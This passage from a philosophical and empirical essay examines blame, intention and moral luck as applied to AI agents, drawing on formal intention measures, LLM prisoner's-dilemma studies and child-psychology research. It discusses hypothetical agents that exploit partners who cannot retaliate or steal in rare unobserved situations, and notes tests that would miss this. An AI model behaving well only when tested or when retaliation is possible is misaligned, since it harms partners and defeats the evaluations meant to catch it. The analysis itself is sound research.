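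Blame is also harder to assign in groups. If each fisherman justifiably believes that all the others will overfish, his blameworthiness for the collapse is close to 0, because his own restraint would change almost nothing. Yet the fishermen together could have saved the lake, so the group, treated as a single agent, has a blameworthiness close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide this shared blame among the fishermen.

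The formula also departs from Kant and Khoury, because it measures the expected effect of a choice rather than the will behind it. Suppose Jones poisons Smith, unaware that Black would otherwise have persuaded him to shoot Smith. If Black was certain to succeed, Jones's blameworthiness for the death is zero, although he meant to kill. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable, partly because nobody could be that certain in practice. Noise can also reduce blame. In a prisoner's dilemma where each move flips with probability ε, choosing to defect makes the executed move 1 − 2ε more likely to be a defection. Blame for that defection, before any adjustment for cost, is therefore 0.75 when one move in eight flips and zero when half of them do, even if the player is hostile.

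### What an agent acts for

Blameworthiness in this sense doesn't require that the agent wanted the bad outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately, with one definition for actions and another for outcomes. An agent intended an action if it had at least one alternative and expected none to be better by its own preferences. It intended to affect an outcome if, roughly, it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. It intended the result it liked best among those it thought possible. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends a cure even if the patient dies. They add that when success is unlikely, it is more natural to say the surgeon hopes for a cure.

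These definitions require more knowledge of the agent than the blameworthiness formula does, because the assessor must know what the agent believed and how much it valued each possible result. Which results count as intended can also depend on how the assessor describes the situation. Suppose a Roller who cares only about money picks the selfish die. If the description treats the split as a single fact, the Roller intends the selfish split. If it also lists each player's earnings separately, the Roller intends to get $4 but doesn't intend the Responder to get nothing, because the Roller would choose the same die whatever happened to the Responder's share.

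Ward, MacDermott and colleagues build on this work in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. To find out which outcome Bob intended, they imagine that one of them is guaranteed whatever he does. If he were sure to get the insurance money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so destroying the car was a side-effect, even though he knew it would happen. Lawyers would call Bob's intent to get the money direct intent. Some legal definitions also recognise indirect intent, which covers side-effects that are almost certain.

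Agents often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Alice might give to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, but not give for any one of these benefits alone. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would remove her reason to donate if she were guaranteed all of them anyway. She also receives the charity's newsletter, but it isn't in that set.

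The same approach could separate motives in the two-dice game. Suppose a Roller picks the fair die when Responders can reward that choice, and is then guaranteed the reward whichever die they pick. If the Roller switches to the selfish die, the reward was at least part of the reason for choosing the fair one. A Roller who keeps picking the fair die had another sufficient reason.

Ward and colleagues also correct a flaw in the earlier definition, which allowed agents to intend outcomes they could not influence. They illustrate the flaw with a recommendation algorithm that benefits when a user falls asleep with the app running. In their version, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only in circumstances where its choice makes a difference, so what it intentionally causes depends partly on luck. Suppose the fair die gives an even split on 1 to 4 and the selfish die on 1 or 2, and that the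 same number would have come up on either. A kind Roller who picks the fair die then intentionally causes an even split on a 3 or 4, but not on a 1 or 2, because either die would have given an even split. In Zimmerman's terms, the roll changes the scope of what the Roller intentionally causes but not the degree of credit, because the reason for the choice stays the same.

To apply this definition directly, an assessor has to know the agent's preferences and its beliefs about what causes what. In a standard philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis didn't intend this death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Ward and colleagues offer a second definition that relies only on behaviour. The assessor intervenes to fix an outcome and watches whether the agent changes course,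 as they did with GPT-4. The two definitions agree if the agent always responds to such interventions in the way that best serves its preferences and changes course only when it gains by doing so, but real agents may not behave this way.

### Agents that pursue goals imperfectly

An agent can pursue a goal without pursuing it perfectly. Its training may have stopped too early, it may be balancing several goals, or it may have learned in a slightly different environment. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, therefore measure how close an agent comes to the best possible pursuit of an outcome. They calculate three probabilities of reaching it: the highest that any reasonable policy could achieve (P_max), the lowest (P_min) and the agent's own (P). The intention quotient locates the agent between the two extremes:

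intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The denominator, called the scope of agency, measures how much the agent could influence the outcome. When it is small, a high quotient means little. Over a series of moments, each quotient is weighted by the agency the agent had at the time.

In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) applied the method to a simulated car that hit a pedestrian on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocked the view. He had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. He counted a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it, and he required an agency of at least 0.5 for a verdict. In the original accident, the car's quotient was 0.73, but its agency was only 0.18. He then varied the slipperiness, the pedestrian's caution and the view to create similar accidents in which the car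 had more control, and compared three drivers.

| Driver | Accidents analysed | Intention quotient | Agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed to hit the pedestrian | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Intentional |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Not intentional |

The assessor needs the agent's full policy, an accurate model of the environment and a list of reasonable policies for comparison, but doesn't need to know the agent's beliefs or preferences. Cano Córdoba says the result is evidence of intention, not proof, since a random agent could behave the same way by chance.

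In the two-dice game, a Roller who picks the selfish die has a quotient of 1 for leaving the Responder with nothing. But the agency is only 1/3, so a single choice would be inconclusive by the standard used for the car. The quotient also can't separate goals from side effects. The Roller would get the same score whether the aim was to hurt the Responder or to earn more money, because the same die does both. Finding out which requires a test like the one for Bob, in which someone guarantees one of the outcomes and sees whether the choice changes.

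### Blame or prediction

If an AI agent meets one of these definitions, it arguably has all the intention that blame requires. To decide whether Bob meant to destroy Alice's car, we ask what he believed and what he would have done in other circumstances, and we could ask the same about software. The definitions also match common judgments about people in many standard examples. Anyone who blames Bob but not a program with the same pattern of choices needs to explain the difference.

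Critics can reply that the definitions distinguish what an agent intended from what it didn't, but assume that the agent can be blamed at all. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner set the problem of free will aside in a footnote and assume that agents always have choices. Khoury's theory makes responsibility depend on mental states, and the two sides disagree about whether programs have any. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that attributing intent to AI is contentious and that their behavioural definition could cover a very broad range of systems. Even a thermostat might meet it, since it stops heating a room once something else guarantees the temperature.

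The critics have the stronger argument so far. A definition that might apply to thermostats can't by itself show that an agent deserves blame, and none of these researchers says what else is required. *Guilty Artificial Minds* found that people are willing to blame artificial agents, but that doesn't show that the agents deserve it.

Intention in this limited sense can still matter for holding people responsible. Cano Córdoba and colleagues want to hold manufacturers to a higher standard when their products cause harm intentionally than when the harm results from negligence or accident. This requires evidence of what the product was steering towards, but it doesn't require the product to deserve anything.

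Predicting behavior requires even less. If Bob burned his garage for the insurance, we can expect him to leave an uninsured garage alone, whether or not he had free will. Knowing an AI agent's intentions would likewise help a developer predict what it will do when the incentives change. Sometimes an agent has no relevant intention, as when GPT-4o, in CoopEval's games, picked its move at random so that the other players couldn't predict it. Some of those moves were cooperative, and by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition they earn no praise unless GPT-4o intended to benefit others. But another player who knew how often GPT-4o cooperated could still have used that to plan their own moves.

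## The case for judging by policies

Suppose two Rollers play the two-dice game, one with a Responder who can retaliate and the other with a Responder who can't. The first Roller picks the fair die and the second picks the selfish one. Someone who judges by intended actions will think better of the first. But if each would have picked the other's die had they swapped Responders, the first Roller gets that credit only through the luck of being paired with a Responder who can retaliate. To treat them fairly, it seems, an assessor has to compare their policies, meaning what each would do with either Responder.

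### Nagel's regress

This comparison is one step in a longer argument by Nagel. Results depend partly on luck, but if we set them aside, we can still judge intentions. People form intentions in response to circumstances they didn't choose, so we set those aside too and ask what a person would have intended in other circumstances. That depends on temperament, which is largely a product of genes and upbringing. If we also set temperament aside, only bare acts of will remain, and these too have causes outside the person's control. The reason for setting something aside is the same at every step, so it is hard to justify stopping anywhere, including where judging by policies stops, after circumstances but before temperament.

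Several philosophers go at least that far. Norvin Richards, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, argues that people deserve to be judged for what they would have done, and that their actions matter mainly as evidence of this. Zimmerman's verdict on Georg, who would have fired if he had heard the insults, rests on the same idea.

In *Moral Luck Defended*, Hanna (2012) rejects this view. His character Jimmy has promised his spouse that he will stop eating at the local McDonald's. Jimmy knows he would give in if he drove past while it was open, so he takes another route. Hanna thinks it absurd to blame him as much as someone who breaks the promise. Another character, Jenny, grew up in a peaceful utopia and never learned to resist tyranny. She would collaborate if she lived under a regime like the Nazis', but Hanna considers those circumstances too remote to make her as culpable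 as a real collaborator.

Rik Peels tries to avoid cases like Jenny's by counting only circumstances that could easily have arisen. Hartman, in *Against Luck-Free Moral Responsibility*, replies with the case of Ben, an average man whose parents nearly boarded a plane that would have crashed because of maintenance errors. Had they died, Ben would have killed several airline employees in revenge. The crash could easily have killed them, so on Peels's view Ben is as blameworthy as a murderer.

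Hanna also doubts that fairness requires these comparisons. He argues that it isn't obviously unfair for one person to come across a drowning baby and have the chance to be a hero while another never does. If he is right, we can judge people by what they do with the opportunities they get, and the argument from fairness no longer gives us a reason to move from judging intentions to judging policies.

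Even if the argument succeeds, the regress continues. Hartman imagines Henry, whose upbringing made him timid, walking away from an insult. With a different upbringing, Henry would have been irascible and attacked the man who insulted him. Zimmerman accepts that Henry is blameworthy for the attack he would have made, too. An AI agent's training is like Henry's upbringing, since no agent chooses its own training data or rewards. But a model trained differently would have a different policy, so asking what it would do is no longer a way to judge the original policy.

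### Desert and prediction

Luck in training matters a great deal in judging what an agent deserves, but much less in deciding whether to release it. If an agent exploits partners who can't retaliate, those partners lose the same amount whether or not the agent could have turned out differently. The developer needs to know how the agent behaves and whether more training would change that behavior.

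People already make some judgments of this kind about each other. Nagel observes that we condemn an envious person as envious even if he warmly congratulates his rivals and does nothing to spoil their success. Kant would have found this incoherent, because nobody can simply decide to stop feeling envy. Hanna reports that Zimmerman thinks luck can affect how admirable or reprehensible a person is, but not how culpable they are. An assessment of an AI agent's policy can resemble a judgment of how admirable or reprehensible a person is, without implying that the agent is culpable.

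David Enoch uses an argument about prediction to defend judging choices over outcomes, but it also supports judging policies. He describes a basketball coach who must decide which player takes the last shot of a tied game. We can judge her choice by the odds she had, whether or not the ball goes in. Enoch thinks we care about such judgments partly because the quality of a choice predicts future behaviour better than its result does. By the same reasoning, her choices across many games should predict her next one better than a single choice does. Predicting whether Jimmy will keep his promise should also take into account his habit of avoiding McDonald's, since it makes him less likely to break it.

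### The value of a policy

A policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action *a* in situation *s*. In a repeated game, the situation includes the moves so far, and game theorists usually call the policy a strategy. The prompts in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) use the same term.

To put a value on a policy, an assessor chooses a measure *u* of how good a result is, such as the co-player's earnings or the number of fish left in the lake. The policy's value is the average of *u* over everything that can vary:

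V(π) = Σ P(s, c) × E[u | π, s, c]

Here *c* is the co-player, and P(s, c) is how often the agent meets *c* in situation *s*. E is an average over chance, including the dice, any execution noise and the agent's own random sampling. The sum runs over every combination of situation and co-player. In a long game the agent's earlier moves affect which situations arise later, so P can depend on the policy.

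In the two-dice game, *u* is the Responder's share of the split, which averages $1.33 with the fair die and 67 cents with the selfish die. The table compares a wary Roller, who usually picks the fair die only when the Responder can retaliate, with one who picks a die at random.

| | Wary Roller | Random Roller |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the fair die if the Responder can retaliate | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of the fair die if the Responder can't | 10% | 50% |
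| Value if nine Responders in ten can retaliate | $1.21 | $1.00 |
| Value if half can | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Value if one in ten can | $0.79 | $1.00 |

Both Rollers keep the same policy in every row of values. The wary Roller does better or worse than the random one depending on which Responders the assessor includes, and when half of them can retaliate, these two very different policies have the same value. Averaging removes the luck of a single roll or a single partner, but the result still depends on which situations the assessor chooses.

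That choice can matter a great deal for language models. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* had five models each play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a copy of themselves, 10,000 games in all, and multiplied all the payoffs in a game by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. This is like switching from dollars to cents, and in standard game theory it should change nothing. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate stayed between 37% and 45%, but Grok 4.20's ranged from 27% to 91%. When no payoff was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more after the instruction "You are selfish" than after "You are cooperative". The experiment doesn't explain either result. A single cooperation rate for Grok would reflect the tester's choice of units as much as the model, so anyone who reports a policy's value also has to report the situations and partners behind it.

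### One defection in ten

A language model given the same prisoner's dilemma prompt many times might cooperate in 90% of its samples and defect in the rest. Any one defection could count as an accident, a choice or a feature of the policy.

Suppose one agent's policy selects defection one time in ten, while a second agent always selects cooperation but has one move in ten flipped by noise. Over many rounds the two agents would defect equally often, but only the first would have selected its defections. Without the noise, the second agent would always cooperate, while the first would still defect one time in ten.

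The case for calling the defection a choice is stronger if the model wrote out reasons for defecting and then acted on them. But those reasons were also randomly sampled, and another sample would probably have contained reasons to cooperate. Chance can affect human decisions too. Nagel cites Joel Feinberg's point that a coughing fit can interfere with a decision as surely as something can deflect a bullet.

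Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of defecting each day, and it cooperated yesterday but defected today. Someone who judges by policies can accept that it chose to defect and still think no worse of it than yesterday. A spotless record may also be luck, since an agent with this policy gets through ten rounds without defecting about 35% of the time. The policy depends on both the model and its settings. If the choice comes down to a single token, lowering the temperature to 0 would make the same model cooperate almost every time.

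It is harder to say whether the agent deserves the same credit on both days. In another version of Zimmerman's example, Georg has a 99% chance of freely killing his target if he gets a clear shot, but never gets one. Zimmerman suggests that Georg is either 99% as responsible as a successful assassin or, more likely, has a 99% chance of being fully as responsible. Hanna replies that neither follows. If Georg got his clear shot and decided not to fire, he plainly wouldn't be 99% as responsible as a killer, even though he had been likely to fire. Similarly, an agent that cooperates today isn't one-tenth guilty of defecting, though its co-players should still expect it to defect one time in ten.

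Philip Swenson's theory of desert, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also shows that what people deserve can be a poor guide to what they will do. In one example, Alice has a 90% chance of rescuing a drowning child. Swenson suggests that she might earn 10 units of praise if she does and 90 units of blame if she doesn't. Her expected desert is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as that of someone who never meets a drowning child. This removes the unfairness of unequal opportunities. But if expected desert is always zero, nobody can use it to choose between a reliable rescuer and an unreliable one.

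In a game of exactly ten rounds, an agent that cooperates in the first nine and always defects in the last has a 90% cooperation rate without any randomness. Its defection is deliberate, and a co-player who knew the policy could predict it and prepare for it. To distinguish this agent from the random one, a tester has to record when it defects as well as how often.

### Inferring a policy from play

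Researchers have tried to infer the rules behind language models' moves. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* calls such rules "behavioural intentions", but states that the models' behaviour doesn't reflect genuine intentions. These rules are policies, so they don't explain why an agent follows them.

The researchers generated artificial games between players following four well-known rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat, and win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats a move that went well and changes one that went badly. Some of the games included 5% execution noise. They then trained several programs to recognise the rules. The best, a neural network designed for sequences, identified the right rule about 94% of the time in noisy games. They applied it to ten-round games between language models and kept only results in which the network gave one rule a probability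 above 0.9. When a game fitted several rules, they counted every rule that fitted.

Win-stay-lose-shift made up 46.5% of the labels for Llama 3.1 405B, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were mostly split between always cooperate (31.7%) and win-stay-lose-shift (29.6%). GPT-4o had the smallest share of always defect, at 10.2%. The findings on language are less reliable because the paper's main text and appendix conflict. The main text reports the most unconditional defection with Arabic prompts, followed by Vietnamese, while the appendix reports the most unconditional defection with English prompts and the most unconditional cooperation with Vietnamese prompts.

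A more basic problem with the method is that if two players cooperate for ten rounds, nobody can tell from their moves whether either would have retaliated. Always cooperate, tit for tat and win-stay-lose-shift all produce the same moves in such a game, because they differ only in situations that never arose. The 94% accuracy also comes from games whose players followed one of the four rules, and language models may follow none of them. In the payoff-scaling study, a later project by much the same team, 94.6% of the tit for tat labels and 97.1% of the win-stay-lose-shift labels went to games that didn't exactly match any of the four rules, so the team treats the labels as resemblances. It also found that all five models' next moves depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's, whereas tit for tat depends only on the partner's.

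Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, compared language models with people. They recreated an earlier experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. In one version, 625 players occupied a grid with about four neighbours each. In the other, 604 players had 2 to 16 neighbours. Two neighbours who both cooperated earned 7 points each, a player who defected against a cooperator earned 10, and everyone else earned nothing. The prompts called the moves "green" and "brown" so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game.

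The researchers tried nine models on the grid and chose a version of Llama 4 for the main comparison because its average cooperation was closest to the human average. They ran each network with fixed neighbours and again with neighbours that changed every round. The table gives the average share of rounds in which a player cooperated, with the standard deviation across players in brackets.

| Network | Humans | Llama 4 |
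|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

Among both people and copies of Llama 4, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, and with fixed neighbours it reached similar levels on the two networks. But people differed from each other much more than the copies did, except on the uneven network with fixed neighbours.

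The rules behind the moves also differed. People's chance of cooperating changed roughly in a straight line with the share of their neighbours who had just cooperated, and the line depended on whether they had cooperated themselves. The model's responses were often steeper and less regular. On the grid with fixed neighbours, its chance of cooperating again after a cooperative move typically differed from the human figure by about 39 percentage points. Replacing a fifth of the agents with ones that moved at random reduced this gap to about 25 points, so human inconsistency doesn't fully explain the difference.

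The researchers selected Llama 4 for its average, so the similar averages on the grid are weak evidence that it plays like a person. The differences in its conditional rules are more informative. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that matching totals may be enough to forecast cooperation under nearly the same conditions, but not to predict how individuals will respond to new incentives or partners.

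### Rare betrayals

Critics of judging by policies can object that a good average may hide an occasional deliberate betrayal. Suppose one agent defects at random in one round out of a thousand. Another steals its partner's savings whenever it has access to them, which happens in one round out of a thousand, and cooperates in every other round. Both agents cooperate 99.9% of the time.

This is a serious objection to judging agents by their cooperation rates, but the policies themselves are easy to tell apart. The first agent has a 0.1% chance of defecting in any situation, while the second always defects in one kind of situation. Even an average can reveal the difference if it measures harm instead of counting moves. If an ordinary defection costs the partner $1 and the theft costs $10,000, the first agent costs its partners about one cent a round on average and the second costs them $10.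 An assessor can also limit the chance of betrayal allowed in each high-stakes situation, so that good behaviour elsewhere can't make up for a high risk there.

The objection is stronger when the assessor doesn't know the whole policy. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen rounds would miss the second agent's theft about 37% of the time, and a test that never offered access to anyone's savings would always miss it. Motives then become useful evidence. If an agent's reasoning suggests that it cooperates only because its partners can retaliate, the assessor has good reason to test what it does when they can't.

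## How children weigh intentions against outcomes

Philosophers on each side of this debate appeal to reactions they expect their readers to share. Psychologists have studied how such reactions develop by asking children to judge other children's accidents and failed misdeeds. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget published the best-known early work in 1932. He told children pairs of stories and asked which child in them was naughtier. In one pair, a well-meaning child accidentally breaks fifteen cups, and a misbehaving child accidentally breaks one. Most children under about ten chose the child who broke fifteen, while older children chose the one who was misbehaving.

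Piaget thought that young children learn what is wrong from what adults punish, and that they associate punishment with bad results. He thought they start to judge by intentions later, as dealing with other children as equals teaches them to see actions from other people's point of view. In his theory, which the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg later extended, judging by intentions completely replaces judging by results.

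The stories about broken cups don't show that children ignore intentions. A child who considers both intentions and damage, but gives more weight to the fifteen broken cups, will answer the same way as a child who ignores intentions. Also, neither character meant to break anything, so the two stories differ in the characters' motives but not in whether they intended the damage.

### Naughtiness before punishment

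Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) separated intentions from outcomes more cleanly in *The development of intent-based moral judgment*. They tested 293 children aged four to eight at a science museum in Boston. Each child heard one story about an accident and one about a failed attempt to do harm. In one accident story, a boy throws a ball towards the box where it belongs but breaks his mother's mirror. In the matching story about a failed attempt, a boy throws the ball at the mirror, but it lands in the box. The researchers checked that the child knew what the boy had wanted and what had happened. Then they asked whether he should be punished and whether he was a "bad, naughty" boy.

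The table shows how many children said yes, counting only each child's first answer about the first story, before any other question could influence it.

| Story | Naughty | Should be punished |
|---|---|---|
| Accident that did harm | 34% | 53% |
| Failed attempt to do harm | 77% | 56% |

Outcomes affected children's judgments about punishment more than their judgments about naughtiness. This difference was absent at age four, appeared at five and grew until eight. In the first story children heard, older children condemned accidents much less than younger ones, but about 70% of children condemned failed attempts at every age. In the second story, only the condemnation of failed attempts changed with age. Cushman and colleagues hadn't predicted this reversal, and they rely mainly on the first story. If they are right to, children between four and eight mostly learn to excuse accidents, because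 they already condemn failed attempts.

The researchers conclude that children first learn to judge naughtiness by intent, which then limits whom they are willing to punish. Older children were less inclined to punish accidents, but whether each child had called the character naughty statistically accounted for 98% of the link between age and punishment, or 75% in the first story alone. Punishment judgments accounted for only 27% of the link between age and naughtiness. When children were asked about punishment first, 52% wanted to punish the accident, compared with 30% when they were asked about naughtiness first. The order of the questions made little difference to judgments of naughtiness.

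Cushman and colleagues explain these results with two mental processes. In the first, which is triggered by harm, people identify who caused it. In the second, they consider what that person intended. The two processes conflict when someone causes harm by accident, but a failed attempt does no harm and so doesn't trigger the first. Contrary to Piaget, they think both processes continue into adulthood. They also argue that if children were only getting better at understanding minds or controlling impulses, their judgments of naughtiness and punishment should have changed together.

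The evidence for this sequence is indirect because the researchers compared children of different ages instead of following the same children as they grew up. They also discarded 28% of the four-year-olds' answers because the children had misunderstood or misremembered the story. In a preliminary test, some four-year-olds denied that a boy had wanted to break a mirror, even though that was in the story.

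### Intentions in infancy

Several experiments suggested that infants care less about outcomes than four-year-olds do, which wouldn't be the case if children simply progressed from outcomes to intentions. In 2013 the psychologist Kiley Hamlin showed eight-month-olds a puppet show in which some puppets tried to help another puppet and others tried to hinder it, with or without success. The infants preferred helpers to hinderers, even when the helper had failed, but they didn't prefer a successful helper to an unsuccessful one. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, nine-month-olds became more impatient with an adult who refused to give them a toy than with one who tried but couldn't.

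Margoni and Surian (2016), in *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments*, describe a U-shaped curve in which children rely strongly on intentions in infancy, weakly in the early preschool years and strongly again later. They find it implausible that children would acquire this way of judging, lose it and acquire it again. They argue that the ability is present throughout, but that a young preschooler who has to answer a question can't yet suppress the obvious response to a bad outcome. An infant who only has to reach for a puppet doesn't face this difficulty.

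This argument assumes that reaching for a puppet expresses something like a moral evaluation, which some researchers dispute. The preference itself is now also in doubt. In an influential 2007 experiment, infants preferred a character who helped another climb a hill to one who pushed it back down. For *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues coordinated 37 laboratories to repeat the experiment and analyzed data from 567 infants. Among those who watched the helping and hindering, about 49% chose the helper, no better than chance.

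This replication didn't include failed attempts, so it doesn't directly contradict Hamlin's 2013 experiment. But that experiment is informative only if infants prefer helpers to hinderers, because an infant who doesn't care about helping would also show no preference between a successful helper and an unsuccessful one. Until someone replicates the puppet experiment on a similar scale, the infant studies offer only weak evidence that concern for intentions comes first.

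### What the question asks

Preschoolers may also rely on outcomes less than many experiments suggest. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew, in *The influence of intention, outcome and question-wording*, repeated parts of two often-cited experiments with 138 children aged four to eight and 31 adults. In one story, Kevin wants to scare his friend Rob with a big spider, but because of a shopkeeper's mistake he gives Rob a puppy instead. The original question was "Is it okay for Kevin to give Rob a puppy?" Someone who thinks badly of Kevin could still sensibly say yes. For half the stories, Nobes and his co-authors asked instead whether the character was good, bad or just okay. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the outcome.

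| Age | Whether the act was okay | Whether the character was good or bad |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 96.7% | 45.9% |
| 5–6 | 94.6% | 29.4% |
| 7–8 | 95.3% | 15.6% |
| Adults | 98.5% | 12.1% |

The adults' answers are the best evidence that the original question was at fault. Nobody thinks adults ignore intentions, so if almost all of them seem to, they probably took the question to be about something else. After the change, the share of answers that followed the outcome also fell from 48% to 36% on the next question, whether the character should get into trouble, although its wording stayed the same.

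When participants still based punishment on the outcome, the researchers asked what the character's parents should do if they found out what the character had intended. The four- and five-year-olds changed 75 of their 104 answers. Some children may therefore have been predicting how parents would react if they saw only the damage. But the follow-up question also reminded the children of the intention, and being asked again may have made them think their first answer was wrong.

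Nobes, Panagiotaki and Engelhardt, in *The Development of Intention-Based Morality*, tried two further changes. In one experiment they asked children what the character had tried to do just before asking for a judgment. In another they also said that the character had been careful, and showed how. A child who blames someone for not looking inside a gift box may be objecting to carelessness rather than the result. In both experiments, even four- and five-year-olds judged mainly by intentions. With both changes, children's punishment judgments resembled adults' from the age of five or six.

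Adults still distinguished more sharply than children between good and bad characters. About a third of the answers from four- to six-year-olds described the character as careless just after the children had heard that he was careful.

These criticisms apply only partly to the mirror stories. Cushman and colleagues asked whether the boy was naughty, not whether the result was okay, and they made sure the children knew what he wanted. But a boy who throws a ball near a mirror is arguably careless. And if children answered the punishment question by predicting what a parent would do, that could explain part of the gap between their judgments of punishment and naughtiness without assuming a new concept of wrongness.

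### Accidents and mistakes

Some intentions are also harder to work out than others. *The ontogeny of intent-based normative judgments* (Proft and Rakoczy, 2019) uses a story in which the wrong fertiliser kills a grandmother's flowers. One girl trips and knocks it off a shelf onto them. Another pours it on because she doesn't know it is the wrong kind. Neither wanted to kill the flowers. Participants compared one of these girls with a third who killed them on purpose.

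Adults made about the same allowance for tripping as for the mistake. Five- and seven-year-olds made more allowance for tripping than for the mistake, and five-year-olds didn't reliably distinguish the mistaken girl from the one who acted on purpose. Proft and Rakoczy point out that judging the mistake takes an extra step, because a child has to infer from the girl's false belief that she didn't mean to kill the flowers before concluding that she is less to blame.

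In a further experiment, they first asked five-year-olds whether the girl had done it intentionally, and corrected any who got this wrong. The children then made about as much allowance for the mistake as other children did for tripping. This shows that five-year-olds accept a mistake as an excuse when an adult points it out, but not that they would recognise the excuse on their own.

Participants of all ages also gave intentions less weight when a character broke an arbitrary rule, such as one allowing only blue paint on a picture of an elephant. Proft and Rakoczy compare this to chess, where moving the king two squares is wrong even if the player has never learned the rules. As with Kevin's puppy, whether the move is acceptable is a separate question from whether the player is to blame.

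### Choosing a playmate

In *An Earlier Role for Intent in Children’s Partner Choice Versus Punishment*, Martin, Leddy and colleagues asked 166 children aged four to nine to each judge characters in twelve stories about deliberate harm, failed attempts and accidents. For six of the stories, the child decided whether a parent should punish the character, for instance by withholding a favourite dessert. For the other six, the child decided whether someone who knew what had happened should invite the character or another child to do an activity, such as joining a hockey team. The type of question children answered first affected their later answers, so the main analysis uses only each child's first six stories.

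About 67% of four- and five-year-olds favoured punishing a character who caused harm by accident, while their answers about failed attempts to do harm didn't differ reliably from an even split. Among eight- and nine-year-olds, about 32% would punish an accident and 87% a failed attempt. But when children chose whom to invite, most in every age group preferred a child they knew nothing about to a character who had tried to do harm and failed. When the character had caused harm by accident, every age group was about evenly split, as we would expect if the accident didn't count against the character. Adults also give intentions more weight when choosing partners than when punishing.

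Martin and colleagues attribute this to the need to predict a partner's behaviour, since intentions are usually a better guide to it than outcomes. The children's explanations fit this idea. About 22% of eight- and nine-year-olds mentioned the character's personality when explaining whom to invite, compared with 5.5% when explaining punishment. Considering someone's personality is closer to judging a policy than a single intention. However, the numbers were small and the researchers ran no statistical tests on them.

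The results are also a problem for Margoni and Surian's explanation. If immature self-control were the only obstacle to using intentions, it should affect both decisions equally. They could reply that a question about punishment draws more attention to the damage, which would make the outcome harder to ignore.

The claim that intentions matter earlier in partner choice depends heavily on the youngest group, whose answers were erratic. About 72% of four- and five-year-olds would avoid a character who had tried to do harm and failed, but only 65% would avoid one who had succeeded, and the second figure didn't differ reliably from an even split. Martin and colleagues don't consider the difference between the two figures meaningful. The choices were also hypothetical, since no child had to play with anyone or give anything up.

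### From development to correctness

Children in these studies give intentions more weight as they get older, but this doesn't show that judging by intentions is more correct than judging by outcomes. Nobes and colleagues encourage readers to see the change as moral progress when they describe a person who judges by intentions as "mature". That reading requires the premise that moral judgments improve with age, and citing the growing role of intentions as proof of improvement assumes that judging by intentions is better.

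In the study by Martin and colleagues, eight- and nine-year-olds were about as willing to punish failed attempts as successful ones, while adults who read the same stories punished successful ones more. If later judgments are better, adults are right to give outcomes some weight in punishment. Appearing early doesn't make a judgment right either, so confirming the infant findings wouldn't show that intentions are the right basis for judgment.

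The studies can show that some outcome-based answers are mistakes. A child who has forgotten that Kevin wanted to frighten Rob hasn't decided that his intention is unimportant, so the child's answer doesn't support judging by outcomes. Hartman's view can't be explained this way, because he knows that the two drunk drivers in his example were equally reckless and still thinks the death matters.

Researchers who ask people to judge an AI agent can run into the same problem as those who asked about Kevin's puppy. In the two-dice game, a Responder might say it was not okay for the Roller to end up with all $4 but still think well of the Roller for picking the fair die. A researcher who asked only about the $4 would wrongly conclude that the Responder judges Rollers by results.

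## How adults judge, punish and choose partners after accidents

Outcomes affect children's views on punishment more than their views on naughtiness, and adults show a similar split. In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) used short stories that separately varied what a character believed would happen, what she wanted and what happened. In one, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. She either expects the heat to burn her partner's hand or doesn't, and she either wants to burn it or only wants to join the metal. The partner either suffers a burn or happens to let go in time. Each participant read eight stories with different settings and answered one question about each on a seven-point scale. Each question was answered by 160 people. The table shows how much of the variation in their answers each factor explained.

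| Question | Belief | Desire | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The percentages depend partly on how strongly the stories varied each factor, so they don't measure the importance of harm in general. But all four groups read the same stories, and harm explained about seven times as much of the variation in blame and punishment as in wrongness. Jenny's belief still explained the most variation in every row.

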